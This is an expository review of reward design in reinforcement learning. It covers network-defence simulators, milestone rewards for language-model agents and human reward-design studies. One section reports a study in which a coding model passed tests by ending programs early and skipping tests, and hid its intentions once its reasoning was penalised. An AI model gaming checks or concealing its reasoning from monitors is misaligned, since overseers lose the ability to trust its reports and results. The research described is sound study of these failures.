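The first simulator, Yawning Titan, comes from *Developing Optimal Causal Cyber-Defence Agents via Cyber Security Simulation* (Andrew, Spillard and colleagues, 2022). Bates and colleagues used it to simulate networks of 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 machines arranged in a line. Each episode lasts 100 steps. The attacker enters at a fixed machine and spreads from there. It attacks on 90% of steps, always successfully, and otherwise does nothing. On each step, the defender can scan the network, restore a machine to remove the attacker, or place a decoy to divert an attack. The researchers also trained agents without decoys.

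They varied who moves first in each step. In the "random" condition, the two orders alternate, so the attacker sometimes moves twice in a row.

The second simulator, MiniCAGE, is a fast version of CAGE Challenge 2, a public competition scenario. *CybORG++* (Emerson, Bates and colleagues, 2024) compares the two versions using six pairings of scripted attackers and defenders, and reports that the rewards matched closely. The network has 13 machines in three zones. The attacker starts with full control of one user machine, and the defender can never remove it from that machine (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023, *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*). It has to get through the enterprise servers to an operational server, which it then tries to disrupt.

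### The five rewards

A network is "clean" here if the attacker controls no machine, presumably apart from its permanent foothold in MiniCAGE. The defender receives these rewards at every step:

| Reward | Yawning Titan | MiniCAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 if the network is clean | +1 if the network is clean and the attacker is still in the user zone |
| Sparse negative | −1 if the attacker controls every machine | −1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server |
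| Combined sparse | both of the above | both of the above |
| Dense | −1 per compromised machine | not used |
| Dense with action costs | the same, and −0.5 for restoring, −0.25 for a decoy, −0.1 for doing nothing | the competition's standard reward |

Under the standard reward, the defender loses 0.1 per step for each ordinary machine the attacker fully controls (not counting the foothold) and 1 for each server. It also loses 1 whenever it restores a machine, and 10 whenever the attacker disrupts the operational server.

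A defender collects the sparse positive reward at every step in which it keeps the network clean, so the reward is not terminal and resembles a reward for ground held.

### Counting compromised machines

If the attacker takes a machine and the defender restores it within the same step, the machine is no longer compromised when the simulator calculates the reward. Bates and colleagues therefore count the compromised machines during the step and again at the end, and use the higher number. If three machines are compromised after the attacker's move and two after the defender's, the step scores 3.

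Lower scores are better. When the attacker moves first, even a perfect defender scores 0.9, because the attacker takes a machine on 90% of steps. A perfect defender that moves first and has decoys scores 0.

One reason to use a separate score is that a score based on reward can change even when the defence doesn't. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) gives an example from a later competition with a team of defending agents. The simulator deducts a point for every order to restore a machine, even if it discards the order because the agent is still busy. When the researchers let one published system send orders to busy agents, it lost 146 more points per episode, although the actions it carried out at each step were the same as before.

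Counting machines also has a drawback, because it gives a user's laptop the same weight as a critical server and leaves out the disruption caused by restoring machines.

### Results in Yawning Titan

The table gives the average number of compromised machines across all five network sizes, for agents that had decoys and trained with PPO.

| Reward | Attacker first | Defender first | Random order | Overall |
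|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined sparse | 0.90 | 0.61 | 4.50 | 2.00 |
| Sparse positive | 0.90 | 0.27 | 6.91 | 2.69 |
| Dense with action costs | – | – | – | 6.21 |
| Dense | 4.13 | 2.98 | 11.75 | 6.29 |
| Sparse negative | 9.31 | 9.01 | 12.54 | 10.29 |

The published breakdown for the dense reward with action costs lists an average of 8.73 compromised machines in a network of five, which is impossible, so only the overall average for that reward is useful.

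The gap between the top two rewards and the dense ones is too large to be due to chance. With 50 machines and the attacker moving first, all 25 agents trained on each of the top two rewards reached the best possible score, and none of the agents trained on the dense rewards did. Results were similar overall for agents trained with DQN, a form of Q-learning, except that the plain dense reward did best when the defender moved first.

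When the attacker moves first, the same strategy is best under both the sparse positive reward and the plain dense reward, so the dense reward did not make a worse strategy the best one. A defender that restores the entry machine at every step ends every step with a clean network. It earns 100 per episode under the sparse positive reward and 0 under the plain dense reward, the highest possible total under each.

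Agents with the sparse positive reward learned this strategy and restored a machine on all 100 steps. Agents with the dense reward restored on 88 steps, placed decoys on the other 12, and lost an average of 493 points per episode. If the attacker takes 0.9 machines per step and the defender restores one, the defender needs about nine steps to recover from a single step without a restore.

So the dense reward changed which strategy training found. Bates and colleagues attribute this to the reward's density and ruled out one alternative explanation, that positive rewards work better than penalties. In a network of ten machines, they subtracted 1 from the sparse positive reward, so that the agent got 0 for a clean network and −1 otherwise, and it did about as well as before. When they changed the dense reward to +1 for each uncompromised machine, the agent still did badly, with about the same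 results as before.

Neither test separates the effect of reward density from that of reward size, though. The sparse rewards stay between −1 and 1, while the dense reward can reach −50 per step in the largest network. Another experiment in the same paper suggests that size could matter. In the version of PPO used there, the policy and the critic share a limit on how much they can change in one update, so large errors by the critic leave little room for the policy to improve. The researchers noticed this when they added various constants to the sparse positive reward. They removed most of the problem by using separate networks and limits, along with some tuning, but they don't report retraining the dense agents this way.

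Earlier work by the same group also shows that the size of penalties can matter. In *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023) divided every penalty in CAGE Challenge 2 by ten. This scaling can't change which strategy is best, yet the average score against one scripted attacker, measured with the original penalties, fell from −17.0 to −43.7.

### Starting in the goal state

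An agent can earn the sparse positive reward from the first step, before it has learned anything, because each episode starts with a clean or nearly clean network. A reward for winning usually lacks this advantage. In Generals.io, for example, an agent moving at random almost never captured the enemy general. Bates and colleagues say this is part of why sparse rewards work in network defence, and they don't claim that such rewards are better in general.

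An earlier paper shows what happens when clean steps are rare. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *Less is more?*, tested the sparse positive, sparse negative and plain dense rewards in Yawning Titan. If the defender moves first and has no decoys, the attacker makes the last move of every step. The network can then end a step clean only if the attacker does nothing, which happens 10% of the time. The average numbers of compromised machines were:

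| Machines in the network | Sparse positive | Dense |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 1.06 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 3.91 | 1.76 |
| 20 | 6.98 | 2.88 |
| 50 | 12.68 | 8.30 |

In networks of ten or more machines, the dense reward did better. With decoys, the defender could prevent attacks and keep the network clean, and agents with the sparse positive reward scored 0, the best possible score, in networks of up to 20 machines.

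The 2026 paper contains the same scores for these conditions, so it extends the earlier experiment rather than independently replicating it. Its headline averages also come from agents with decoys. Without decoys, the sparse positive reward averages 4.58 and the plain dense reward 5.84, a much smaller gap than with decoys. The combined reward still averages 1.97.

The failure at ten machines again came from the training. All 25 agents with the sparse positive reward found the best strategy in that network when trained with the modified and tuned version of PPO. The dense reward was not tested under the same conditions, and this result makes that omission more important.

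### A penalty that fades

The sparse negative reward gives the agent less to learn from as it improves. In Yawning Titan, the agent loses a point only when the attacker controls every machine. Once it can prevent that, the penalties stop, and the reward provides no signal for further improvement.

This reward does change which strategies are best, because it gives poor defences the same return as excellent ones. An agent earns 0 whether it always saves one machine out of 50 or all 50. When the attacker moved first, agents that had decoys and were trained with this reward averaged 0.0 per episode, the highest possible return, while the attacker controlled 9.3 machines on average.

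### A narrower gap in MiniCAGE

In MiniCAGE, the average number of compromised machines was 1.29 with the sparse positive reward, 1.35 with the combined reward, 1.41 with the standard reward and 2.77 with the sparse negative reward. The 95% confidence intervals for the sparse positive and standard rewards overlap slightly (1.24 to 1.34 and 1.31 to 1.51). In the worst 5% of cases, the sparse positive reward did worse than the standard one, with 3.11 compromised machines compared with 2.02.

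The agents' behaviour differed much more than these scores. The table gives averages per episode:

| | Sparse positive | Combined sparse | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All restores | 66.3 | 75.2 | 85.6 |
| Restores of user machines | 62.9 | 62.9 | 16.3 |
| Attacker gains full control of a user machine | 20.6 | 22.2 | 4.2 |
| Attacker gains full control of an enterprise server | 1.3 | 2.7 | 21.8 |
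| Attacker gains full control of the operational server | 0.3 | 3.9 | 8.1 |
| Attacker disrupts the operational server | 0.28 | 2.56 | 0.03 |

Agents with the sparse positive reward restored machines less often than those with the standard reward, although nothing penalised them for restoring. They also kept the attacker mostly on user machines.

The rewards may explain this. Under the standard reward, restoring a user machine carries the same penalty as leaving it compromised for ten steps, so an agent that considers only the immediate penalty will often leave it alone. The attacker can then move on to the servers, where the defender has to keep restoring machines. Under the sparse positive reward, losing any machine stops the reward, so the agent does better to restore a user machine at once.

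Bates and colleagues consider this a better defence because user machines give an attacker the least access. But these agents had about nine times as many disruptions of the operational server, which the standard reward penalises most. They also scored worse on the standard reward, averaging −1.37 per step compared with −0.99 for agents trained on it.

The extra disruptions explain little of that gap. With a 10-point penalty for each disruption, 0.25 more per episode account for only 2.5 of the roughly 38 points per episode. Servers that stayed compromised for longer might explain the rest, but the published counts aren't enough to tell.

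Bates and colleagues suggest that the agents trained on the sparse reward may have explored too little to learn to protect the operational server. Alternatively, the safest way to protect it may be to sacrifice the enterprise servers and keep the attacker stuck there. In that case, the standard and sparse rewards would favour different strategies.

### How good were the standard agents?

The agents trained on the standard reward averaged −0.99 per step, or about −99 per episode, which is far from the best strategy for that reward. In the 2023 experiments, agents trained on the same reward averaged −16.0 against the same scripted attacker over episodes of the same length. Kiely and colleagues report that the leading entries in the original competition averaged between about −11 and −14.

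Every restore deducts a point, so an agent that averages −16 can restore at most 16 machines per episode on average. The agents in the 2026 comparison restored 86. The standard reward therefore doesn't favour constant restoring, and these agents hadn't learned to avoid it. The 2023 agents trained for three times as many episodes, with settings from a competition-winning agent, while the 2026 agents used default settings. The finding that sparse rewards lead to fewer restores might not hold with better training.

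Good agents also used different strategies under the standard reward. Of three leading competition entries, two relied heavily on decoys, while the third concentrated on finding the attacker and removing it before it gained full control.

Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks also tried adding a positive reward to the standard one whenever the agent would otherwise have received 0 for a step. The agents could already learn from the penalties, and neither +0.1 nor +1 significantly improved their score against the attacker used in the later study. The +1 reward made the score worse against another attacker.

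### Servers outside the reward

A reward can also change which machines an agent defends. In *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) modified CAGE Challenge 2 to include database, front-end and authentication servers that didn't count towards the reward. Agents trained on this reward protected the operational server and left the other three undefended.

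The researchers then trained agents with a bonus for actions that protected the neglected servers. In a network of 16 machines, agents with the largest bonus took these actions on about 91% of steps, while agents without the bonus never took them. The share fell sharply in the largest networks, even though the researchers trained new agents for each network size and gave them more training in larger networks. They suspect the bonus became too rare, or too small relative to the rest of the reward, for the agents to learn from it. They used five seeds, so a single bad run is unlikely to explain the drop.

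All these results come from simulators with scripted attackers that take turns with the defender. Bates and colleagues point out that real attackers don't wait their turn and may change their methods. The study's count of compromised machines relies on information only a simulator can provide, so it is useful for testing rewards but not for running a defence.

Bates and colleagues also tested only a few dense rewards, none of them potential-based. They leave open whether a designer can construct a suitable potential when the defender sees only part of the network's state.

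## Outcome and milestone rewards for language-model agents

The simulated network defenders chose from a short list of actions and could earn or lose reward at every step. A language-model agent writes its actions as text, such as a search query, a click or a line of code, and often gets a single reward at the end. Researchers in this field call this reward an outcome reward, a terminal reward based on whether the task succeeded.

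### One result for many steps

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To turn it into an agent, a program gives it a task and a record of events so far. The model writes an action, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the record. The program repeats these steps until the agent stops or reaches a step limit.

Many recent studies train language-model agents with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that works without a critic. The agent attempts the same task several times. GRPO calculates each run's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the run's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then applies that advantage to every token the agent wrote in the run.

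Suppose two of eight runs succeed and earn 1, and the rest earn 0. Each successful run then has an advantage of +1.73, and each failed run has an advantage of −0.58. If a failed run contains 19 good actions and one bad one, all 20 actions get −0.58. If all eight runs fail, every advantage is 0 and the agent learns nothing from them.

Longer tasks make this worse. If an agent gets each step right 80% of the time and must get every step right to succeed, it completes 11% of ten-step tasks, and all the runs fail in 40% of groups of eight. With 20 steps, it completes about 1% of tasks, and all the runs fail in 91% of groups.

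*Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) looked for these problems in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. Under GRPO, 39% to 47% of training runs completed at least one subgoal but failed the task. Among actions that several runs took in the same state, GRPO at the peak gave more than 40% a positive advantage in one run and a negative one in another. Such conflicts average out over enough runs, but they slow learning.

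### Checking steps or checking answers

Researchers first compared the alternatives in mathematics. Process supervision gives feedback on each step of a solution, while outcome supervision checks only the final answer. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) found that both produced similar numbers of correct answers on school-level problems. But getting correct reasoning as well required feedback on the steps or a learned reward model that imitated that feedback.

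In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used harder problems and about 800,000 human labels for individual steps. They trained one model to judge steps and another to judge whole solutions, then had each pick the best of many candidate solutions. The step judge's picks were correct for 78% of problems and the solution judge's for 72%. The study tested choosing between finished solutions, so it doesn't show what happens when a model trains against a step judge for a long time.

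DeepSeek-AI (2025) rewarded its reasoning model for correct answers and the required format instead of using learned process rewards. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, individual steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to check for correctness. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labels are too expensive at scale. The company also expected a learned reward model to lead to reward hacking, and retraining that model would take more computing power and complicate training.

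Zheng, Mo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* that rewarding every valid action can also leave an agent stuck taking correct but useless steps. Milestone methods reward only a few recognisable events, so they don't have to judge every step.

### How ADMIRE, BEACON and MileGPO reward milestones

Zheng and colleagues' method, ADMIRE, trains agents that operate a phone from screenshots. When the agent first completes a task, GPT-4o reads the successful run and writes a short list of milestones, such as clicking the search button. It revises the list if a later run finds a better route. A smaller language model then compares the description of each action with the next milestone on the list and gives a similarity score s. A score above 0.75 counts as reaching the milestone. The reward for a step is

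R = outcome + 0.5 × format + 0.3 × 0.99ᴱ × M

The outcome reward is 1 for every step of a successful run and 0 for every step of a failed one. The format term is −1 for an invalid action and 0 otherwise. The weight on the milestone reward M decreases with E, the number of training epochs so far, falling from 0.3 to about 0.11 after 100 epochs.

In a successful run, M is s at a step that reaches a milestone and 0 elsewhere. In a failed run, M is k/K at every step, where k is the number of milestones reached so far and K the number on the list, plus 0.5 × s at a step that reaches one. With four milestones, s = 0.8 and the starting weight of 0.3, the rewards are:

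| Step | Successful run | Failed run |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first milestone | 1.00 | 0 |
| Reaches the second milestone | 1.24 | 0.27 |
| Later step, still two milestones | 1.00 | 0.15 |

A valid step in a failed run can never earn more than 0.45, so every valid step in a successful run earns more.

Wang and colleagues' method, BEACON, splits each run into segments that end at milestones, which are events a program can detect in the environment, such as picking up or heating an object in ALFWorld. The last action before a milestone receives the full milestone reward, and each earlier action in the segment receives 0.95 times as much as the one after it. Actions after the last milestone receive no milestone reward.

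Adding up these rewards would favour slow runs. With a milestone reward of 1, a three-step segment earns 2.85 in total and a ten-step segment 8.03. BEACON therefore compares each action's reward with the average reward per step among runs that reached the same milestone. If only these two runs reached it, their means of 0.95 and 0.80 give an average of 0.88. The first action of the ten-step segment then gets −0.25, and the first action of the three-step segment gets +0.03. BEACON then adds GRPO's usual advantage, which depends only on the outcome.

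*MileGPO* (Qian, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looks for milestones by comparing runs. It builds on GraphGPO, an earlier method that merges a group of runs into a map of states and gives an action more credit the closer it brings the agent to success. This often produces ties, as in WebShop, a simulated online shop, where 72.7% of pairs of actions from the same state received the same credit.

MileGPO breaks ties by treating states on successful runs as possible milestones. A state scores higher if:

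- runs that visit it succeed more often than the group as a whole
- many of the successful runs visit it
- it has many connections on the map, which counts for less.

Suppose four of eight runs succeed. Four runs visit a certain product page and three of them succeed, so the page scores 0.25 for its higher success rate and 0.75 for appearing in three of the four successes. The shop's front page, which all eight runs visit, scores 0 and 1. Both pages therefore total 1 before connections count, although reaching the front page doesn't indicate progress. MileGPO therefore also raises or lowers a state's score according to whether moving there brought the agent closer to success and whether that move worked better than the alternatives. A state can count as a trap and carry a penalty if it appears only in failed runs and either several runs visit it or one run revisits it.

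### Success rates

The table compares each method with agents trained on outcomes alone and with the best other method in the same set of experiments. ADMIRE's phone agents have 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and all the other agents have 1.5 billion. AndroidWorld and MobileMiniWob++ test phone agents, and ScienceWorld consists of simulated science experiments.

| Method and test | Outcome only | Best other method | With milestones |
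|---|---|---|---|
| ADMIRE, AndroidWorld | 39.7% | 36.2% | 44.0% |
| ADMIRE, MobileMiniWob++ | 51.1% | 58.8% | 61.1% |
| ADMIRE, WebShop | 50.0% | 51.7% | 57.0% |
| BEACON, ALFWorld | 72.8% | 86.1% | 91.4% |
| BEACON, WebShop | 56.8% | 65.0% | 75.6% |
| BEACON, ScienceWorld | 21.1% | 25.8% | 45.3% |
| MileGPO, ALFWorld (new settings) | – | 91.5% | 94.6% |
| MileGPO, WebShop | – | 76.2% | 78.6% |

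For ADMIRE, the other method is a process reward in which GPT-4o judges whether each step helps. For BEACON, it is GiGPO, which compares actions that different runs took in the same state. For MileGPO, it is GraphGPO on ALFWorld and GiGPO on WebShop.

Results from different papers aren't comparable, even on the same test. Zheng and colleagues measured a 50.0% success rate for GRPO on WebShop and Wang and colleagues measured 56.8%, while Qian and colleagues quote 71.4% from earlier work.

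Several of the gaps also amount to only a few tasks. ADMIRE's lead over the outcome reward on AndroidWorld is five tasks out of 116, although the paper marks it as statistically significant. On the hardest tasks, the agent scored 14.3% before training, 9.5% after training on outcomes and 19.0% with ADMIRE, matching three, two and four successes out of 21. MileGPO's lead on ALFWorld is about four tasks out of 134.

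BEACON's most striking result is on long ALFWorld tasks, where it succeeded 92.9% of the time, compared with 53.5% for GRPO. These figures are identical to those for one type of task, finding and moving two objects, so they come from a small part of a test with only 128 episodes. BEACON and MileGPO each used one training seed, and Qian and colleagues varied the seed only in testing.

### When milestones mislead

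The ablations show that milestones can hurt performance when the outcome has too little influence. Without the outcome-based advantage, BEACON's success rate on ALFWorld fell from 91.4% to 23.4%, far below GRPO's. Wang and colleagues explain that the agent can learn actions that reach a milestone but lead to failure later. On WebShop, the same change lowered the success rate only to 67.9%, still above GRPO's, because milestones there lead more directly to a purchase.

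ADMIRE's results fit this pattern. Performance on AndroidWorld was similar for starting weights between 0.3 and 0.75 but fell at 0.9. At that weight, reaching the last milestone in a failed run can earn up to 1.35, more than the 1 earned for an ordinary step in a successful run.

Poorly chosen milestones may be worse than none. When Qian and colleagues gave every candidate milestone the same weight, success rates were 89.7% on ALFWorld and 73.8% on WebShop, slightly below GraphGPO's 91.5% and 74.8%. Weighting candidates by their scores raised the rates to 90.9% and 77.2%. MileGPO clearly beat GraphGPO on ALFWorld only when it also checked local progress.

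BEACON worked fairly well even when milestones were missing. With half of them removed at random, it succeeded in 82.8% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 74.2% when the cuts were placed at arbitrary points.

One BEACON ablation gives an idea of how noisy the results are. It gives every action in a segment the same reward, so each reward equals the average. By the published formula, the milestone advantage is then always zero, and the method should behave like GRPO. On ALFWorld it did, scoring 71.8% to GRPO's 72.8%. On WebShop it scored 64.1% to GRPO's 56.8%, a seven-point gap that the formula can't explain.

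Zheng and colleagues gradually lowered the weight of ADMIRE's milestone reward, much as other researchers faded dense rewards in strategy games, but agents trained with a constant weight did just as well. Removing the reward for progress in failed runs caused the largest drop in performance. Revising the milestones during training had little overall benefit for the 7-billion-parameter agent, which averaged 52.6% over the two phone tests with revised milestones and 52.2% with a fixed list written by people.

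### Did the agents' strategies change?

Success rates can't be used to tell whether the agents' style changed, and none of the three papers reports how many steps the trained agents took or how often they went in loops. The best evidence is the share of runs that reached a milestone without finishing, which after 150 rounds of training was 39% under GRPO and 13% under BEACON. BEACON's agents therefore did not settle for collecting milestones. But this share falls automatically when more runs succeed, so identifying a change in style would require data on how far the remaining failures got.

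BEACON also learned faster, reaching 60% success on ALFWorld after 50 rounds of training instead of 120. Its reward favours short routes to each milestone, which should reduce wasted steps, but the paper shows this only in an example of how it assigns credit. The published algorithm has no explicit rule against counting the same pick-up twice, so an agent could in principle put an object down and pick it up again for more milestone credit. Counting such loops would show whether this happens.

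ADMIRE's reward could encourage a different kind of wasted effort. Under the published algorithm, a failing agent that has reached three of four milestones receives 0.75 × 0.3, or about 0.23, at every later step, even if it does nothing useful. If all the runs in a group fail, the agent receives more for these idle steps than for the useful steps it took before the first milestone. Runs stop after 20 steps, which limits the waste.

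Zheng and colleagues counted how often agents reached each milestone in one task, deleting a note. With a fixed list, the agents mostly reached the first two of four milestones, and with a revised list they regularly reached all four. The revised list had been adapted to what the agents were already doing, so the counts could rise without any change in the agents' behaviour.

MileGPO's traps directly penalise some revisits. However, an agent gains milestone credit by approaching a milestone and loses nothing by moving away unless it approaches a trap. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that this scheme lacks the guarantee of potential-based shaping. Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle went round in circles because it was rewarded for progress but not penalised for retreat. MileGPO should be less vulnerable to this problem because it compares actions from the same state instead of adding up credit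 over a run.

A success rate can leave out much of what an agent did, as two WebShop runs from early in training show. The task was to buy a shirt in a particular colour, size and fit for less than $40. In the successful run, the agent took 28 steps, 22 of which changed nothing on the page. It kept clicking on options it had already chosen or that didn't exist, then bought the shirt. In the failed run, the agent bought the same shirt after five steps without choosing the fit and received a partial score of 0.9. The success rate counts the first run as a success and the second as a complete failure, without recording the repeated clicks or the early purchase.

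### Does model size matter?

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, conclude that smaller models benefit from rewards that change in stages, while larger ones do well with a simpler dense reward. The researchers trained agents to plan trips in TravelPlanner, a test in which the agent looks up flights, hotels and other details and must satisfy every constraint. Only the reward differed between training runs. The table gives success rates on 1,000 test tasks.

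| Reward | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit for each constraint met | 33.1% | 47.0% | **62.8%** |
| Credit for each full group of constraints met | 30.1% | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Success only | 33.8% | 46.6% | 60.9% |
| From constraint credit to success only, in stages | **34.9%** | **49.9%** | 57.0% |

All four rewards score the final plan, so none is a milestone reward in the sense used here. "Dense" means that an incomplete plan can earn partial credit, not that the agent is rewarded while producing it. The study therefore provides evidence about partial credit for a result, but little evidence about rewarding steps towards it.

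The advantage for small models is also slight. The smallest model did only 1.1 points better with the staged reward than with a reward for success alone, which is less than the uncertainty of about 2 points from testing on 1,000 tasks. The largest model did 5.8 points worse with the staged reward, a more convincing difference.

The pattern changed when the researchers tested the same agents on questions that required searching Wikipedia. The smallest model did worst with the staged reward, averaging 16.9%, compared with 25.6% with the reward based on groups of constraints. The 3-billion-parameter model still did best with the staged reward. Model size alone is therefore not a reliable guide to which reward to use.

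### Passing the tests without solving the task

An outcome reward gives an agent no reason to collect milestones forever, as the CoastRunners boat did with its targets. But the agent can still exploit the automated check of the outcome. In coding, this check is usually a set of tests that the finished program must pass.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI describe such a case in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. During training, a model learned to end a program before all the tests had run and still receive credit for passing. It also learned to skip tests. These tricks worked across its training tasks and became widespread because they were easier than writing the code.

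The researchers could often detect the cheating by having another model read the agent's written reasoning, where the agent sometimes stated its plan openly. But when they added a heavy penalty for such reasoning to the training reward, the agent learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating.

Weak tests also distort evaluations. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) cites findings that many reported successes on SWE-bench, a test based on real software problems, reflect weak tests or leaked training data instead of a working fix. A higher score may therefore not reflect better programming, though this doesn't show that the models learned to cheat. The survey also warns that measures of progress used in training and evaluation may share mistaken assumptions, so an agent could appear to improve on both.

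### Hidden tests, verified milestones and measured progress

Hidden tests are one remedy, since a function that simply returns the expected answers to the visible tests will fail on new inputs. But hidden tests would not have stopped the model that ended programs early, because the tests never ran. To prevent that, the grader has to confirm that every test ran and passed. Developers also need to keep some tests out of training entirely, because an agent may learn to exploit any test that affects its reward, even one it never sees.

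Some milestones are also easier to fake than others. BEACON checks whether something has changed in the environment, while ADMIRE compares descriptions of actions. On 500 pairs labelled by people, ADMIRE's comparison was right 81.3% of the time and GPT-4o 85.4%, but GPT-4o took about 70 times as long. The BEACON ablation showed that even a perfectly verified milestone doesn't mean the agent will finish the task. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that every added reward gives the agent something else to exploit.

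In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) aim to reward progress without changing which policies are best under the outcome reward. They list the intermediate results in a reference solution and reward the agent for each new one it reaches. If the list has ten points, including the final answer, and each adds 1 to the reward, an agent that reaches eight but never the answer earns 8. An agent that finds the answer by another route and reaches only three other points earns 4. Fu and colleagues therefore credit all ten points as soon as the agent reaches the answer, much as the football simulator awarded uncollected checkpoint bonuses after a goal.

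The total then depends only on how far the agent gets, and only a correct answer earns all ten points. If some policy always finds the answer, it earns the maximum under both rewards, so the best policies are the same. If no policy does, the best policies may differ. Suppose a cautious approach always earns eight points and then fails, while a bold one finds the answer 60% of the time and otherwise earns nothing. Under the progress reward, the cautious approach averages eight points and the bold one six, but only the bold approach solves the problem. Potential-based shaping would avoid this by subtracting the eight points at the end of a failed run. Fu and colleagues deliberately let the agent keep them so that it can learn from failures.

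Their analysis shows why rewarding progress can be worth the risk. If an agent reaches each of n points with probability p, the signal-to-noise ratio of learning under an outcome reward shrinks in proportion to p raised to the power n/2. At p = 0.8, that factor is 0.33 for ten points and 0.01 for 40. Rewarding progress at each stage avoids this exponential decline. On very hard mathematics problems, agents trained on outcomes made no progress, while those rewarded for progress reached the correct final answer on more problems. But the guarantee is weakest for models that almost never succeed, which benefit most from the extra reward, because they are the least likely to have a policy within reach that always finds the answer.

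## How people design rewards, and how to check one before training

Fu and colleagues worked out mathematically when their progress reward would favour the same policies as the outcome reward. Most designers instead work by trial and error, training an agent on a reward, watching what it does and adjusting the reward. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners who had recently designed a reward, and 22 had worked this way. Only two had evaluated their reward by scoring example trajectories (records of what an agent did in an episode), which can be done without training.

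### The Hungry-Thirsty task

Booth and colleagues studied the effects of trial and error in a task simple enough for a computer to work out the best policy. An agent spends 200 steps on a small grid, 4 × 4 or 6 × 6, with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry on every step unless it has just eaten. It can eat only at the food, and only if it isn't thirsty. On each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks.

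The true score is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry. Drinking earns nothing under this score, but the agent has to drink to be able to eat, so water works like a milestone. A designer sets four rewards, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The right-hand column shows what one participant in the study described below chose:

| State | True score | One participant's reward |
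|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.5 |
| Fed but thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1 | 1 |

### Rankings that change with the algorithm

The researchers first tested 5,196 reward functions of this form, with values between −1 and 1. They trained ten Q-learning agents on each and ranked the rewards by the true score their agents accumulated during training. Then they changed a setting and ranked the rewards again.

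They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair the same way, −1 if they order every pair the opposite way, and 0 if they agree on half the pairs. Tau was 0.07 between the rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, which means they agreed on only about 54% of pairs, ignoring ties. It was 0.11 between the rankings for two learning rates, which control how far each new experience shifts the agent's estimates. For 107 rewards tested with four algorithms, tau ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

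Chance probably explains some of this disagreement, because each score is an average of only ten runs and many of the rewards may be about equally good. But Booth and colleagues retrained agents on the most extreme cases. One reward gave 0.1 for being fed and not thirsty, and −1 in every other state. Over 1,000 new runs with this reward, agents were fed on about 47 steps per episode with a discount factor of 0.8, and on about 6 with 0.99.

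Another reward at first seemed to give 46 fed steps per episode with DDQN, a neural-network form of Q-learning, and almost none with A2C, a policy-gradient method. In 30 new runs, the gap narrowed to about 28 with DDQN and 3 with A2C. Some narrowing is normal when researchers choose a case because it is extreme, but the gap is still large.

Unlike the learning rate or the algorithm, the discount factor can change which policy is best. The results from varying the learning rate or algorithm therefore show only which policies training finds and how fast. For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was the true score.

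### Thirty experts, sixteen faulty rewards

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, 17 of them PhD students, an hour to train the best agent they could. The participants chose the reward, the algorithm and its settings, and they could watch the true score as their agents trained. They thought aloud as they worked. Those whose agents finished in the top ten earned a $10 bonus.

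Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average. Nearly all of them (97%) used shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the true score alone.

To check the submitted rewards, the researchers calculated the best policy under each and measured how well it did on the true score. With food and water in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 rewards led to as good a policy as the true score did. With food and water in opposite corners, only 14 did. The other 16 experts had written rewards whose best policy did worse on the true score, and further training would only have brought their agents closer to that policy.

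The reward in the table is one of those that worked in the first layout and failed in the second. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking is hungry but not thirsty, so it earns 0.5 on nearly every step. If the food is three steps away, as it can be in a 4 × 4 grid, going back and forth between food and water earns an average of roughly 0.6 per step, so that is the better policy. If the food is nine steps away, the agent has only a 39% chance of reaching it before becoming thirsty. Going back and forth then averages about 0.4 per step, so the best policy is to stay at the water and go hungry.

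The participant who wrote this reward had noticed the danger, remarking that an agent would rather collect positive rewards at the water than search for food. But about 83% of participants chose rewards by comparing how good the states were, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. A fairly good reward seems right for being hungry but not thirsty when that state is only compared with the others, but the agent can stay there and collect the reward for 200 steps. Agents in µRTS had a similar incentive to keep harvesting.

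### Rewards tuned to one algorithm

A reward can encode the task correctly and still be overfit. Booth and colleagues call a reward overfit when it does better than some alternative with the algorithm and settings used to tune it, but worse across a wider range of algorithms and settings.

To check for overfitting, the researchers retrained agents on every reward each participant had tried, using three standard algorithms. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layout, 15 had discarded a reward that clearly outperformed their submission with at least one of the algorithms. One participant discarded a reward that gave about 28 fed steps per episode with DDQN and submitted one that gave 0.2. This test is lenient about what counts as overfitting, since a discarded reward only had to beat the submitted one with any one of the three algorithms.

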